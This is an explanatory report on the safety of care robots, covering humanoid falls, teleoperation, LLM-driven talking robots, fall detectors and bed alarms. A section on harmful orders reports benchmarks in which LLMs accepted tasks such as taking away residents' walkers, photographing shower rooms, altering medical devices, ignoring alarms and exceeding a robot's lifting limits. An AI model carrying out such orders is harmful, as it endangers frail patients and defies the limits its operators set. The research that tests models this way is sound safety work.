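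In October 2025, a Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with NEO at the company's headquarters. SlashGear writes that a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot for every task. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, according to SMARTmania, and it almost fell while closing the dishwasher.

Production began in earnest the following spring. 1X (2026) announced in April that the first robots from its new factory would go to its own laboratory and to internal tests in homes, and that customer deliveries would follow in 2026. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* took this to mean by the end of the year. In the autumn, 1X was still taking pre-orders, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* described the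 deliveries as planned. It is therefore unconfirmed whether any paying customer had a NEO by early December 2026.

If deliveries go as planned, rare accidents will soon matter. 1X says it sold more than 10,000 robots in five days. If 10,000 robots each fell once a year, there would be about 27 falls a day. If one fall in 500 hit a person, 20 people would be hit each year.

### What a remote operator adds

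If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, its owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who steers the robot while watching through its cameras. The owner has to grant the operator access by voice or phone, and rings on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. Owners can also steer the robot themselves from anywhere.

A human operator can understand things that no policy has learned. If the woman with dementia says in dialect that the robot should leave her cardigan alone, the operator may understand from her tone. The operator can also notice that a pan is smoking, or that the thing on the floor is a hearing aid.

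But an operator whom the owner has to book can't serve as a safety monitor, because nobody is connected when the robot gets stuck across the bathroom door at three in the morning. Continuous supervision would solve that, but it would need many more operators and a constant camera feed from the home.

Delay limits what even an attentive operator can do. Suppose the images and commands together take 0.2 seconds to travel and the operator takes 0.3 seconds to react. If the robot's hand is moving at half a metre a second, it covers 25 cm before it stops. This is tolerable when it is putting away plates, but not when someone has just stumbled into its path. The expert who steered AIREC was also too slow to stop the mannequin from slipping.

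The connection to the operator can also fail completely. SlashGear reports that a Tesla humanoid collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its operator apparently disconnected. The video doesn't show what the software was doing, so the cause is unconfirmed. Still, a robot that needs an operator for its arms must be able to balance without one. 1X says that a computer inside NEO handles safety-critical functions, which is the right arrangement if those functions include balance and stopping.

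1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and lets owners mark rooms the robot may not enter, such as the bedroom or bathroom. SMARTmania points out that blurring faces still leaves letters on the table visible, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it may not enter. Privacy and safety conflict more sharply in care, because the bedroom and bathroom are where people need help with dressing, washing and using the toilet. An operator who sees only a blurred face may miss that someone is in pain or has turned blue.

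Owners can refuse to share data for training, but 1X depends on recordings from homes to improve the robot. A person with dementia may not understand that a stranger is watching through the robot's cameras, even if the colour of its rings signals this. A relative can consent on their behalf, but isn't the person being recorded.

### Why switching off a two-legged robot makes it fall

An emergency stop usually cuts the power to the motors. A robot on a wide wheeled base then stays where it is, unless it is carrying someone. A two-legged robot can fall, because it stays upright only while its motors constantly correct small movements of its body. When the body sways forward, the ankles push the toes down or the robot takes a step. In Helix 02, System 0 makes these corrections 1,000 times a second.

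Without power, the corrections stop. If the joints go limp, the knees and hips fold and the robot crumples. If brakes lock the joints, it tips over like a plank. For a plank of length *L* that pivots at its feet, a small lean θ₀ grows over time *t* roughly as

θ(*t*) = θ₀ cosh(*t*/τ), with τ = √(2*L*/3*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.73 metres tall, τ is about 0.34 seconds. A lean of 2 degrees becomes a lean of 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds, less time than many frail people would need to get out of the way.

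If a humanoid topples like a rigid plank of height *L*, its top reaches the floor at √(3*gL*), or about 7 metres a second. This speed depends on height, so NEO would fall nearly as fast as Figure 03. NEO has about half the mass, so it would carry about half the energy (roughly 250 joules against 520). Its soft covering would spread the force of the impact, but 30 kg landing on someone with brittle bones could still break a hip.

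Cutting the power can make a humanoid fall, so a better safe state is to sit or kneel down under power. That takes time, free floor space and working motors, and the fault that triggered the stop may have removed one of these. Sitting down also takes support away from a resident who is leaning on the robot. Designers therefore have to decide which faults justify cutting the power and accepting a fall, which is one reason balancing robots need their own safety standards.

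NEO's near-fall at the dishwasher suggests that two-legged robots can also fall without an emergency stop. An operator was steering the robot at the time, so the operator's commands, the balance software or both could have caused the near-fall.

### Three people hit in 2026

Three incidents with humanoids in 2026 raise the same question about what caused them. In February, a humanoid recovering from a fall kicked a bystander. That same month, an older spectator in Chengdu, China, collided with a humanoid while trying to avoid it. In August, a humanoid kicked a child in Xiangyang, China.

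It is hard to tell from watching a robot kick someone whether a learned policy, a fixed routine or a remote operator caused it. More than one may be involved. An operator may start a dance with one button, a recorded routine may supply the movements, and a learned controller may adjust the legs to keep the robot upright. If a learned policy caused the kick, engineers could add people to its training. Better training would not stop a fixed routine from hitting anyone within reach, and an operator might need a better view.

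The robot that kicked a bystander in February was recovering from a fall, and the kick was plausibly part of an attempt to get up or regain balance. If the robot had learned to get up in a simulation without people, nothing in its training would have penalised it for sweeping a leg through a space where a person might be. But engineers can also program such a movement by hand, so the kick alone doesn't show that the behaviour was learned.

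The Chengdu collision may not have involved a malfunction. The spectator was trying to get out of the way, and a person and a robot that dodge to the same side can collide even if the robot moves as intended. The robot's avoidance may also have been faulty. For care, the person's reaction matters more. Someone who steps back from a robot in a nursing-home corridor may trip over a walker and break a hip without the robot touching them, and a count of collisions would omit that injury.

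The kick in Xiangyang shows that a child was within reach of a moving leg, but not that the robot detected the child, let alone chose to kick. Only a recording of the robot's commands, sensor readings and any operator's inputs could distinguish the possible causes. Keeping people farther away than the robot's legs can reach is a simple precaution that would have helped with both kicks.

Factories can use barriers to separate robots from people. Figure's previous humanoid worked at a BMW plant for about 1,250 hours, but Market Business News reports that BMW had added safety barriers and partitions. Those hours are useful evidence about wear and dropped parts, but they provide little evidence about whether a robot can safely make a bed with an elderly person standing beside it, because a home has no room for a fence.

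### Whether household humanoids deserve priority

Aude Billard, a roboticist at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in 2026 against making household humanoids a priority. Simpler care robots partly support her view, since a feeding arm on a table can't fall on anyone. A wheeled robot with two arms could tidy a single-floor flat, including picking up toys, with much less danger of toppling than a legged humanoid.

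Makers of humanoids answer that a human shape suits homes because doors, stairs and kitchens were made for people, as Gulf News summarises the case. Figure adds that wheeled robots need enough open floor to drive and turn, while a humanoid can squeeze past a bed and lean over it, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. The argument is good for homes with stairs or very narrow gaps, but weaker for nursing homes, which have to let wheelchairs through anyway.

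Training data may be a better reason to build robots in human form. Figure's comparison suggests that a humanoid can learn a lot from videos of people, which are much cheaper to collect than demonstrations by robots. But most of what a robot can learn from a video of someone folding a towel is how to move its arms and hands. A wheeled robot with human-like arms could probably learn much of the same skill, although nobody has shown this with Index.

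In June 2026, the Associated Press reported on a robot that was helping an ailing couple. For people in that position, a machine that picks up and fetches things could mean fewer risky trips across the room, and waiting ten years for a safer design would leave them without that help in the meantime. A single household can show whether a robot is useful, but not that serious injuries are rare. If a robot worked in one home every day for a year without hurting anyone, the true rate could still be as high as about three injuries a year, by the rule of three.

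Household humanoids are easier to justify for people who can keep out of the robot's way and call for help than for people who can do neither. An owner with arthritis can sit in the kitchen while the robot makes the bed, and can tell it to stop. Someone with dementia may walk in while the robot is working and pull on the duvet.

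## Talking robots run by language models

Most talking robots for older people never touch anyone, but what they say can still lead a person to do something harmful or fail to do something necessary. If the 86-year-old woman asks whether she has taken her heart tablets and the robot wrongly answers no, she may take them twice.

Earlier talking robots mostly picked their replies from scripts. Newer ones often use a language model, a foundation model that writes text, so people can talk to them about anything in their own words, but nobody has checked the replies in advance.

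### From a resident's voice to the robot's answer

Suppose the woman says, "I haven't had my tablets." A microphone picks up her voice along with the television, and software has to detect when she has finished speaking. If she pauses to find a word, the software may pass on only half a sentence.

A speech recogniser then turns the sound into text. *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) lists features of older voices that make this harder, including slow or quiet speech, hesitations and imprecise consonants. The woman's dialect and missing dentures make it harder still. If the recogniser misses one short sound, the text becomes "I have had my tablets."

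The language model receives this text together with a prompt, which contains the developers' written instructions, and often notes from earlier conversations. For each possible next piece of text, it calculates

P(next piece | prompt, conversation so far)

The model then picks a likely piece of text, adds it to the reply and repeats the calculation. The misheard sentence is now part of the conversation. Unless the recogniser also passes on how uncertain it was, the model has no indication that the sentence may be wrong, and "Good, then you're done for today" is a likely reply. Even a perfect transcript wouldn't include what is in the pill box, but the model may still produce a plausible answer.

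Next, a synthetic voice reads out the reply. If the woman has hearing loss, she may hear "take" and "tablets" but miss the "don't" before them. Some robots also show the text on a screen, which helps people who can see and read it.

Some systems let the model trigger an action, such as messaging a carer or fetching an object. A misheard sentence can then make the robot move wrongly or fail to message a carer when the person needs help.

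Someone with dementia may also forget how to get the robot's attention. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) describes a comparison of a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a robot in dementia care. Participants talked readily to all three, but the robot took more mental effort because they had to address it by a set name.

### Mostly conversation, with few reports of failure

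Qiu and colleagues found in their review that talking robots run by language models still rarely act physically. Developers usually add a language model to an existing robot, such as the small humanoid NAO, and leave its movement software largely unchanged. In a few cases the model chooses among limited physical functions, for example adjusting how a feeding robot behaves. None of the systems continuously observes the room and the person and works out new movements in response.

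Qiu and colleagues call the safety mechanisms "relatively modest". Many developers simply instruct the model not to give medical advice, which relies on the model that makes the mistakes to prevent them. Others restrict the model to approved sources, such as a hospital's own information. That should reduce invented facts, but a leaflet that is right for most patients can be wrong for someone with kidney failure. The restriction also can't help if the robot has misheard the question.

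A third approach is to keep a human between the assistant and the older person. In one system, a voice assistant collects an older person's symptoms and sends a summary to a clinician, but gives no advice itself. This is probably the strongest of the safeguards, provided the clinician reads the summary in time.

Robots can also give a stock reply when they are unsure. In one field deployment, 47% of logged requests ended with one. A reply such as "I didn't understand" is much better than a made-up medication dose, but it doesn't help someone who has just said she can't breathe.

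Qiu and colleagues single out the 47% figure because researchers rarely publish such figures. Few studies report how often the system failed or nearly failed, how often a person had to step in, or when a carer should step in. The article is a perspective, not a systematic review, so it gives no percentage for "few".

Many of the studies also did not test the systems with their intended users. Healthy older adults tried out a system for cognitive stimulation, and some evaluations of dementia systems used invented patient profiles or included no people with dementia.

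### Usability at a Paris day hospital

In one of the better field studies, Blavette and colleagues tested ARI, a wheeled humanoid 165 cm tall, with 65 patients and 32 relatives or friends at a geriatric day hospital in Paris. The robot greeted people, reminded them about hygiene, explained the consultation, gave directions and offered entertainment.

The researchers tested three versions, each with different people. The first used an older dialogue system and scored 47.9 out of 100 on a usability questionnaire covering things like ease of use and confidence. The second used the language model Vicuna-13B and scored 57.4. A refined version of the second scored 69.3, just below the 72 that the researchers treat as the threshold for a marketable product.

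The gain after the language model was added was not statistically significant. Only 14 people had tried the first version, and their scores varied widely, so the 9.5-point difference has a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 points. The third version brought a clearer gain, but it had better speech recognition and speaker tracking as well as a better prompt. The study therefore can't show how much of the total improvement came from the language model.

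A companion paper, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025), gives more direct evidence about errors. Researchers watched videos of 130 exchanges between 28 patients and the first two versions, and classified what went wrong.

| Share of exchanges | Older dialogue system (36) | With the language model (94) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot failed to understand | 47% | 17% |
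| Irrelevant or inappropriate reply | 36% | 15% |
| Reply cut off | 0% | 15% |
| Technical fault | 11% | 12% |
| Patient got what they asked for | 25% | 74% |

This is a large improvement, although about a quarter of the exchanges still failed. The language model also introduced a new kind of error, in which replies stopped halfway. When a patient asked where the toilets were, one reply broke off before it gave the door to start from. An incomplete reply about directions is a nuisance, but one about medicines could leave out a warning.

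The true error rates may have been higher, since the researchers excluded some patients because of technical malfunctions. They recruited 41 patients but analysed only the 28 who completed a session and appeared clearly on video.

Neither paper measured harm. A robot can become more dangerous while its usability score rises, because people may enjoy a fluent answer and never find out that it was wrong. Patients might also not report faults, since some blamed their own hearing or their mask when the robot failed.

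The study also tested the robot under easy conditions. Each person had one session in a quiet room with a researcher present. The study excluded people with severe cognitive impairment, and the patients' average score on a standard memory and thinking test was close to normal. They weren't there to ask about doses or call for help, so the results provide very little evidence of how the robot would handle either.

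### Pilots with residents and families

Navel is a 72 cm tall robot with large, expressive eyes. The German care provider Evangelische Heimstiftung has tested it in two nursing homes since late 2023. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026), residents talked with it at least two or three times a week, for 10 to 30 minutes, alone or in groups of up to five. A trained member of staff started every session and stayed with the residents.

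Staff reported that residents often enjoyed the conversations and that the robot sometimes got people talking to each other. But it didn't measurably reduce the workload, and staff often had to spend extra time on the robot. They also wanted faster replies and more reliable speech recognition. The provider's own institute did the evaluation. The published account doesn't include the number of residents or a count of errors.

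That account mentions natural language processing but doesn't name a language model. Navel probably uses one, since it chats about residents' lives, jokes and poems. The pilot is reasonable evidence that such conversations can go well when a carer is in the room to correct a mistake or comfort someone, but it provides hardly any evidence about leaving a resident alone with the robot.

*UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) describes a University of New Hampshire project that has put autonomous robots into the homes of people with dementia and their families. The project involves five families for about six months each, and one of the five pilots was complete by November 2025. The robot uses sensors around the home to decide when to give reminders, alerts or step-by-step help. In one home, it suggested that a man go for a walk with his wife when the temperature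 passed 65°F (18°C). Another family needed an alert because the husband, who was recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night.

The team tailored the software to each household. Momotaz Begum, who leads the technical work, said that generalist AI was not ready for robots that directly serve people in such settings. The published description doesn't mention a language model, and the reminders it describes don't need one. Fixed reminders are safer in one way, because the family can check every sentence beforehand. But a robot limited to them can't answer unexpected questions, and tailoring the software meant more development work for each new household.

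Five families are too few to estimate how often anything goes wrong, and the team had not published outcomes when Sanborn wrote. The team planned to run a randomised trial next.

Other programmes are much larger. Barcelona's programme includes 600 home robots, New York State has been giving older residents the tabletop companion ElliQ since 2022, and local governments in South Korea hand out Hyodol, a talking doll. Recent versions of ElliQ and Hyodol use language models. Programmes of this size could reveal rare harms that a five-family pilot would miss, but only if someone records what the robots say and follows up on complaints, hospital visits and unanswered calls for help.

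### Harm without contact

Talking to a robot can delay help in an emergency. Suppose an elderly woman tells the robot that she has a strange pain in her arm, and it replies with sympathy and a question about her grandchildren. If she believes the robot will call someone, she may not press her alarm button.

She could then be worse off than without the robot. If the button works 99% of the time and the robot fails to understand 17% of calls (the rate of ordinary comprehension failures in Paris), relying on the robot instead would raise the share of missed calls from 1% to 17%. But if she has fallen and can't reach the button, a robot that understands most calls is a big improvement. It makes sense to have both, and to tell her repeatedly that the button is the one to rely on.

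A truthful answer can also hurt. If a woman with memory loss asks when her husband is coming home and the robot tells her that he died six years ago, she may grieve as if for the first time, and do so again the next day. If the robot says he is on his way, it deceives her. Human carers often respond by asking about her husband or talking about how she feels. A language model can be prompted to do the same, but the robot may not detect that she has started to cry.

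A model's prejudice can also affect the expressions a robot shows people. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked the small model Mistral 7B which expression a robot should show to different people. Its answer was sadness for people described as old or elderly, and happiness or surprise for most others. Residents may find it demeaning to get a pitying look from a robot every morning.

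Deception and attachment are harder to judge. The German provider aimed not to deceive anyone, and residents generally saw Navel as an object, yet one said, "I have grown attached to him." If the robot makes her afternoons better, that attachment seems mostly good. It becomes a problem if relatives visit less because she has company, or if she loses the robot.

Dependence can also wear down abilities that a person still has. Zhong and Schmiedel give the example of a resident who lets a robot handle simple tasks like switching on the light, and so loses some mental stimulation and, gradually, autonomy. In New Hampshire, one man asked for a daily reminder to wear the right shoes on his walks, then found it intrusive because he already knew. He was able to tell the researchers, but someone with more advanced dementia might become irritable without anyone connecting it with the robot.

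Robots that depend on a company's servers can stop working when the company closes. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its talking robot for children, would lose its main functions. Parents had to explain this to children who had grown fond of the robot. A resident with dementia might forget such an explanation and keep looking for the robot. Research projects carry a similar risk because every study ends, and the New Hampshire prototype also depends on graduate students to maintain it. A provider could reduce the harm by requiring that robots have a basic offline mode and be withdrawn gradually.

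The published accounts of the Paris, German and New Hampshire projects mention no injuries. But they don't describe any follow-up to find out whether people had acted on bad advice, called for help without getting it, or missed the robot afterwards.

### Orders that a robot should refuse

A language model that can control a robot's movements needs to recognise harmful orders. These may come from a confused resident, an abusive relative, or a speech recogniser that has misheard a harmless request.

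Azeem and colleagues gave four chatbots from December 2023 a list of 31 harmful tasks and asked whether each task was acceptable for a robot. A chatbot based on Llama 2 accepted ten, ChatGPT eight, Google's Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. The only task all four accepted was moving people's mobility aids into a corner, with no sign that the owners had agreed.

If a robot takes away a resident's walker, she may be unable to reach the toilet, or may try to get there anyway and fall. But taking it away is helpful if she has asked the robot to clear the floor. A carer might also order the robot to remove the walker to keep a restless resident in her chair, which amounts to restraining her. To tell these cases apart, the system needs to know who gave the order and whether the walker's owner agreed, and the wording of the order may not include either fact.

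The wording of a task also affected whether the chatbots accepted it. All four rejected a task labelled as sexual predation, but two accepted one that described photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. Azeem and colleagues ran each task only once under each form of the question, and the chatbots are long out of date. The results are therefore more useful for showing which harmful orders the chatbots accepted than for estimating how often current models fail.

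Newer models still have the same weakness. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models, released up to April 2026, by giving them control of a simulated robot in a patient's room and issuing 270 harmful orders. On average, the models violated medical ethics in response to 54.4% of the orders. They refused openly destructive orders more often than plausible ones, such as orders to change a medical device's settings or ignore an alarm.

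The median violation rate was 23.7% (about 64 of the 270 orders) for proprietary models and 72.8% (about 197) for open-weight models, which anyone can download. This gap creates a dilemma for hospitals, because an open-weight model can run on their own computers and keep patients' conversations private. The Paris project ran Vicuna on its own servers partly for privacy. Newer and larger open-weight models were safer, so hospitals can reduce the problem while still running the model themselves. Extra training on medical text made no significant difference overall.

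The test covered only the models' plans. GPT-5.4, which was one of the models tested, judged every response. Nakao and Takemoto checked 45 of its judgements by hand and found them consistent with their own. They switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, so some models might do better in normal use.

Often a robot has to notice a danger that nobody has mentioned. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark with test scenes based on real reports by American emergency departments. In one scene, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's case in his mouth. Three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in written scenes 92% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, where the best score was 74%. They also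 did worse on video than on text, with GPT-5's accuracy 40% lower.

The benchmark also tests whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot. For example, the instructions may say that the robot can't lift more than 20 kg, and the model has to point to objects in a picture that the robot is allowed to pick up. The best model broke the limits in 38.6% of cases, and the worst in 75%. The high score on written scenes is the least relevant of these results, because a care robot works mostly from video and has to choose actions.

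A model that does a task well may still do it unsafely. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 completed more tasks than any other planning model, but 41% of its runs were both successful and unsafe.

Other orders are harmless but unclear or impossible, such as "move that over there" when nobody is pointing. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired 6,069 such orders with photographs. The best model refrained from acting on only 39% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, refrained on 16.5%. In care, a robot that guesses might bring someone else's glasses or medication.

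Better prompting raised the Gemini model's score to 93.6%, which suggests the model could often recognise a bad order but didn't check for one unless told to. But a robot that refused everything would score 100% on this test, so the score doesn't measure whether the model would still carry out sensible requests. Prompting helped much less against harmful orders. When Nakao and Takemoto added a safety reminder to the least safe models' instructions, violations fell only modestly.

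Google released a successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026, along with a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the benchmark, which tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe steps, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. These skills are closer to what a care robot needs than naming an injury from a written scene.

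Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. It can stop a humanoid when someone comes near and resume once the area is clear. Stopping this way suits a robot tidying a room, but a robot that helps someone dress has to work while that person is near.

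*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official description of the model, tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work such as healthcare. Even a robot offered only for companionship could end up doing such work, because residents choose what to talk about and one might mention chest pain during a chat about the weather.

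## Fall detectors and home sensors

A talking robot usually detects a fall only if the person tells it. Fall detectors and home sensors raise the alarm by themselves, which matters when someone is unconscious, confused or out of earshot. They don't touch anyone or give advice, so most of the harm they can cause comes from missed falls, false alarms, and people skipping checks because a sensor is there.

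Scheurer, Koch and colleagues (2019) report in *Optimization and Technical Validation of the AIDE-MOI Fall Detection Algorithm* that about half of older people who fall can't get up without help, even if they aren't injured. An hour or more on the floor counts as a "long lie" and can lead to dehydration, hypothermia and muscle damage. According to *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection*, lying on the floor for a long time may double an older person's risk of death. Alarm buttons are of limited help because only about 20% of people who fall use a worn alarm to call for help.

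### How a sensor infers a fall

A wearable detector contains an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes. The software usually combines them into one number:

*M* = √(*a*ₓ² + *a*ᵧ² + *a*_z²)

When the wearer is still, the magnitude of the measured acceleration, *M*, is 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity. It drops below 1 g while the body is falling, jumps at the impact and settles near 1 g if the person stays down. A simple detector sets a threshold for each of these phases. A learned detector calculates the probability of a fall from a few seconds of data. Sitting down hard can produce a similar pattern, and someone who slides slowly down a wall may produce almost no impact.

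Camera systems use software to locate the person's joints in each image and classify the posture, for example as lying on the floor. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the reflections to estimate how high the body is and how fast it is moving down. It works in the dark and doesn't record a recognisable picture. A pressure pad on a bed registers only that the person's weight has gone. Door sensors provide even less information. If no door has opened for a day, the resident may have fallen, but she may also have a cold or be staying with her daughter.

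### Acted falls and real ones

Real falls are too rare to record easily. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that recording 100 of them takes about 100,000 days of monitoring. Most researchers therefore ask healthy young volunteers to fall on purpose. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a review of the field, lists a prototype that correctly classified all 105 staged actions by seven people. Only 35 were falls, so the prototype could still miss about 8% of staged falls, and the test provides little evidence about real ones.

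Aderinola and colleagues measured the difference between staged and real falls by training six methods on 465 staged falls and testing them on 150 real falls by 54 people. The real falls came from a collection of clinically verified falls whose participants were 76 years old on average. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of falls detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect method. Five established methods scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on staged falls, but between 0.37 and 0.62 on real ones. Most of them rarely raised false alarms, and scored lower on real falls because they missed them. Mantis, a foundation model for sensor data, detected 99% of the staged falls and 37% of the real ones.

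The sixth method, which the researchers built so that they could inspect what it had learned, suggests a reason. Young volunteers dropping onto a mat apparently land harder than many older people who fall to the floor. When the method learned from staged falls, its strongest signs of a fall all included an impact above 2.5 g. When it learned from real falls, the signs also included impacts between 1.8 and 2.5 g, which overlap with vigorous everyday movement.

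Training on real falls improved the results a lot, with four of the methods scoring between 0.80 and 0.83. These methods did nearly as well with a quarter to half of the 112 falls available for training. A few dozen real falls may therefore be more useful for training than hundreds of staged ones, although this result comes from a single dataset.

Scheurer and colleagues had a similar experience with a sensor stuck to the bodies of 20 people, aged 86 on average, more than half of whom had dementia. The original software, based on young volunteers' falls, detected 3 of 11 real falls. After the researchers retuned it on the older people's data, it detected 80% of recorded falls in a second phase. But the sensors recorded only 31 of the 41 falls that participants and their carers wrote down. If the same share went unrecorded in the second phase, the system detected only about 60% of all falls.

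Detectors trained on staged falls don't always do this badly on real ones. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a detector trained on volunteers imitating the most common ways older people fall. It caught 8 of 10 real falls, though with so few falls the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

### False alarms in a home with 100 residents

Published averages for nursing homes include 1.7 falls per resident a year, in *Robots in Nursing Homes*, and 2.6, in Scheurer and colleagues. Suppose that a home has 100 residents who each fall twice a year, and that its detector catches 80% of falls and raises one false alarm per resident every ten days. In a year:

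- The residents fall 200 times. The detector catches 160 of these falls and misses 40.
- The detector raises 100 × 0.1 × 365 = 3,650 false alarms.
- The share of alarms that are real is 160 / (160 + 3,650), or 4.2%.

Staff would answer about ten alarms a day and find someone on the floor about once every 24 alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise at most one false alarm per resident every 228 days.

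The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, and published rates vary widely. In *costream*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025) ran detectors over continuous recordings of real falls instead of short clips. The best method caught 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour at its standard setting, and 94% with 3.41 an hour at a more sensitive setting. The table assumes 80% detection throughout.

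| False alarms per resident | Where the rate comes from | Alarms a day in the home | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 a week | Scheurer and colleagues, after retuning | 3 | 15% |
| 1 every ten days | The example above | 10 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 an hour | Lowest rate for the detector that caught 8 of 10 falls | 120 | 0.4% |
| 0.35 an hour | *costream*, standard setting | 840 | 0.05% |

The figures in the last row are probably too pessimistic. Each recording lasted 20 minutes and had a fall near the middle, so the recordings left out the long hours when people sleep or sit still. The figures in the first row may be too optimistic for more active people, since most of the participants used a walking aid.

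An alarm is more likely to be real when the people being monitored fall more often. *Reduction in Fall Rate in Dementia Managed Care Through Video Incident Review* gives an average of 4.05 falls a year for nursing-home residents with dementia. If each person in the example fell four times a year, the share of alarms that are real would rise to 8%, but the detector would miss 80 falls a year.

### Detecting a fall and preventing one

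A fall usually takes less than a second, so an alarm that detects it can only shorten the time the person spends on the floor. To prevent a fall, the system has to react earlier, for example when someone sits up in bed, and a carer has to arrive in time. Hospitals have used bed and chair alarms for this purpose for decades.

Trials have not shown that bed alarms prevent falls. In a 2012 trial, Shorr and colleagues randomly assigned hospital units to an effort to increase the use of bed alarms. Kulkarni, who summarised it for family doctors, notes that fall rates didn't differ significantly but that the trial was too small to settle the question. A 2018 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined two trials. According to *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, it put the risk of falling with alarms at 0.93 times the risk without them. The 95% interval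 ran from 0.38 to 2.24, which is consistent with alarms cutting the risk by more than half or more than doubling it.

Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, tested alarms by taking them away. All 18 wards in their Melbourne trial began with their usual alarms. Pairs of wards then switched, in randomly chosen months, to few alarms or none. Hospital representatives had decided beforehand that the alarms would be worth their cost if they prevented at least 2 of the roughly 10 falls that the wards averaged per 1,000 bed days.

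Over 157,037 bed days, using fewer alarms raised the estimated fall rate by 0.22 per 1,000 bed days, and using none raised it by 0.90. Neither increase was statistically significant, nor were the differences in injuries. The upper limit of the estimated increase was just below the agreed margin of 2 falls per 1,000 bed days for wards with fewer alarms, but 3.68 for wards without alarms, so removing alarms completely could still be harmful. Patients on wards without alarms reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often.

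The trial probably understates any effect on the patients who had alarms, because the wards that were supposed to stop using alarms kept some in use, and the share of patients with one fell by only about 10 percentage points. In describing another trial of removing alarms, UC Davis says there is strong evidence that alarms don't prevent falls in hospitals. The intervals are less conclusive than that, but they give hospitals little reason to rely on alarms.

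The delay before anyone arrives may explain part of the result. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 52% of alarms were false and nurses who weren't already in the room took 65 seconds on average to respond. That would be a very good response time for someone already on the floor, but it is often too late to help someone who gets up and falls within ten seconds to avoid the fall.

### Whether AI monitoring does better

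Software that recognises risky movements could give staff more warning than a pressure pad. AmbIGeM, a sensor that hospital patients wear, alerts staff before a fall. Pham, Visvanathan and colleagues (2022) report in *Cost-Effectiveness and Value of Information Analysis* that a trial of the sensor found no overall effect. Injurious falls were less frequent in a subgroup, but the researchers analysed that subgroup only after the trial, so the finding needs a new test.

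*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,002 admissions to a South Korean cancer ward after AI cameras were installed with 3,002 similar admissions from before. Patients fell 17 times with the cameras and 20 times without them. Six falls with the cameras caused injuries, compared with four without. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a performance test, the system had detected 99.7% of falls, but it mainly alerted nurses to people who were already on the floor, squatting or bending over. Cameras can also reveal falls that would otherwise go unreported, which would make the system look less effective than it is.

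An Italian hospital reported a better result with cameras that also warn nurses when someone tries to leave the bed or stays in the toilet too long. In *Prevention of falls in hospitalized patients*, Gervasi, Perego and colleagues (2025) counted 5 falls in monitored beds and 15 in unmonitored ones. The fall rate was 57% lower with monitoring, but the 95% interval ran from 88% lower to 24% higher.

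After adjusting for patient differences, the researchers reported a 79% reduction with a much narrower interval. That precision is hard to believe with only 20 falls. Their model scaled the margin of error by a measure of scatter that becomes very small when most patients never fall, which probably made the result look more certain than it was. Still, nurses had tended to give the monitored beds to higher-risk patients, which would hide some of the benefit. The study is mildly encouraging, but it wasn't randomised.

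All five patients who fell in monitored beds had triggered an alert, but the nurses couldn't get there in time. Better recognition wouldn't have helped these patients unless the alerts had come earlier or more nurses had been nearby.

Keeping people in bed to prevent falls makes them lose strength and independence. UC Davis notes that American regulators treat alarms in nursing homes like physical restraints, which staff may use only when medically necessary. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* recommends using a bed-exit alarm to help people do what they were trying to do. For example, if a woman with dementia gets up because she needs the toilet, the carer should take her there.

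### What privacy leaves out of view

The Korean system blurs its video, blurs it further when staff close the curtains for a procedure, and records no sound. The hospital put no cameras in bathrooms. These protections are sensible, but people also fall in bathrooms, where they turn on wet floors and pull down their clothes. *Robots in Nursing Homes* reports that 66–75% of residents' falls happen in their own rooms. If a home monitors only the places where 70% of falls happen and detects 80% of those, it detects 56% of all falls.

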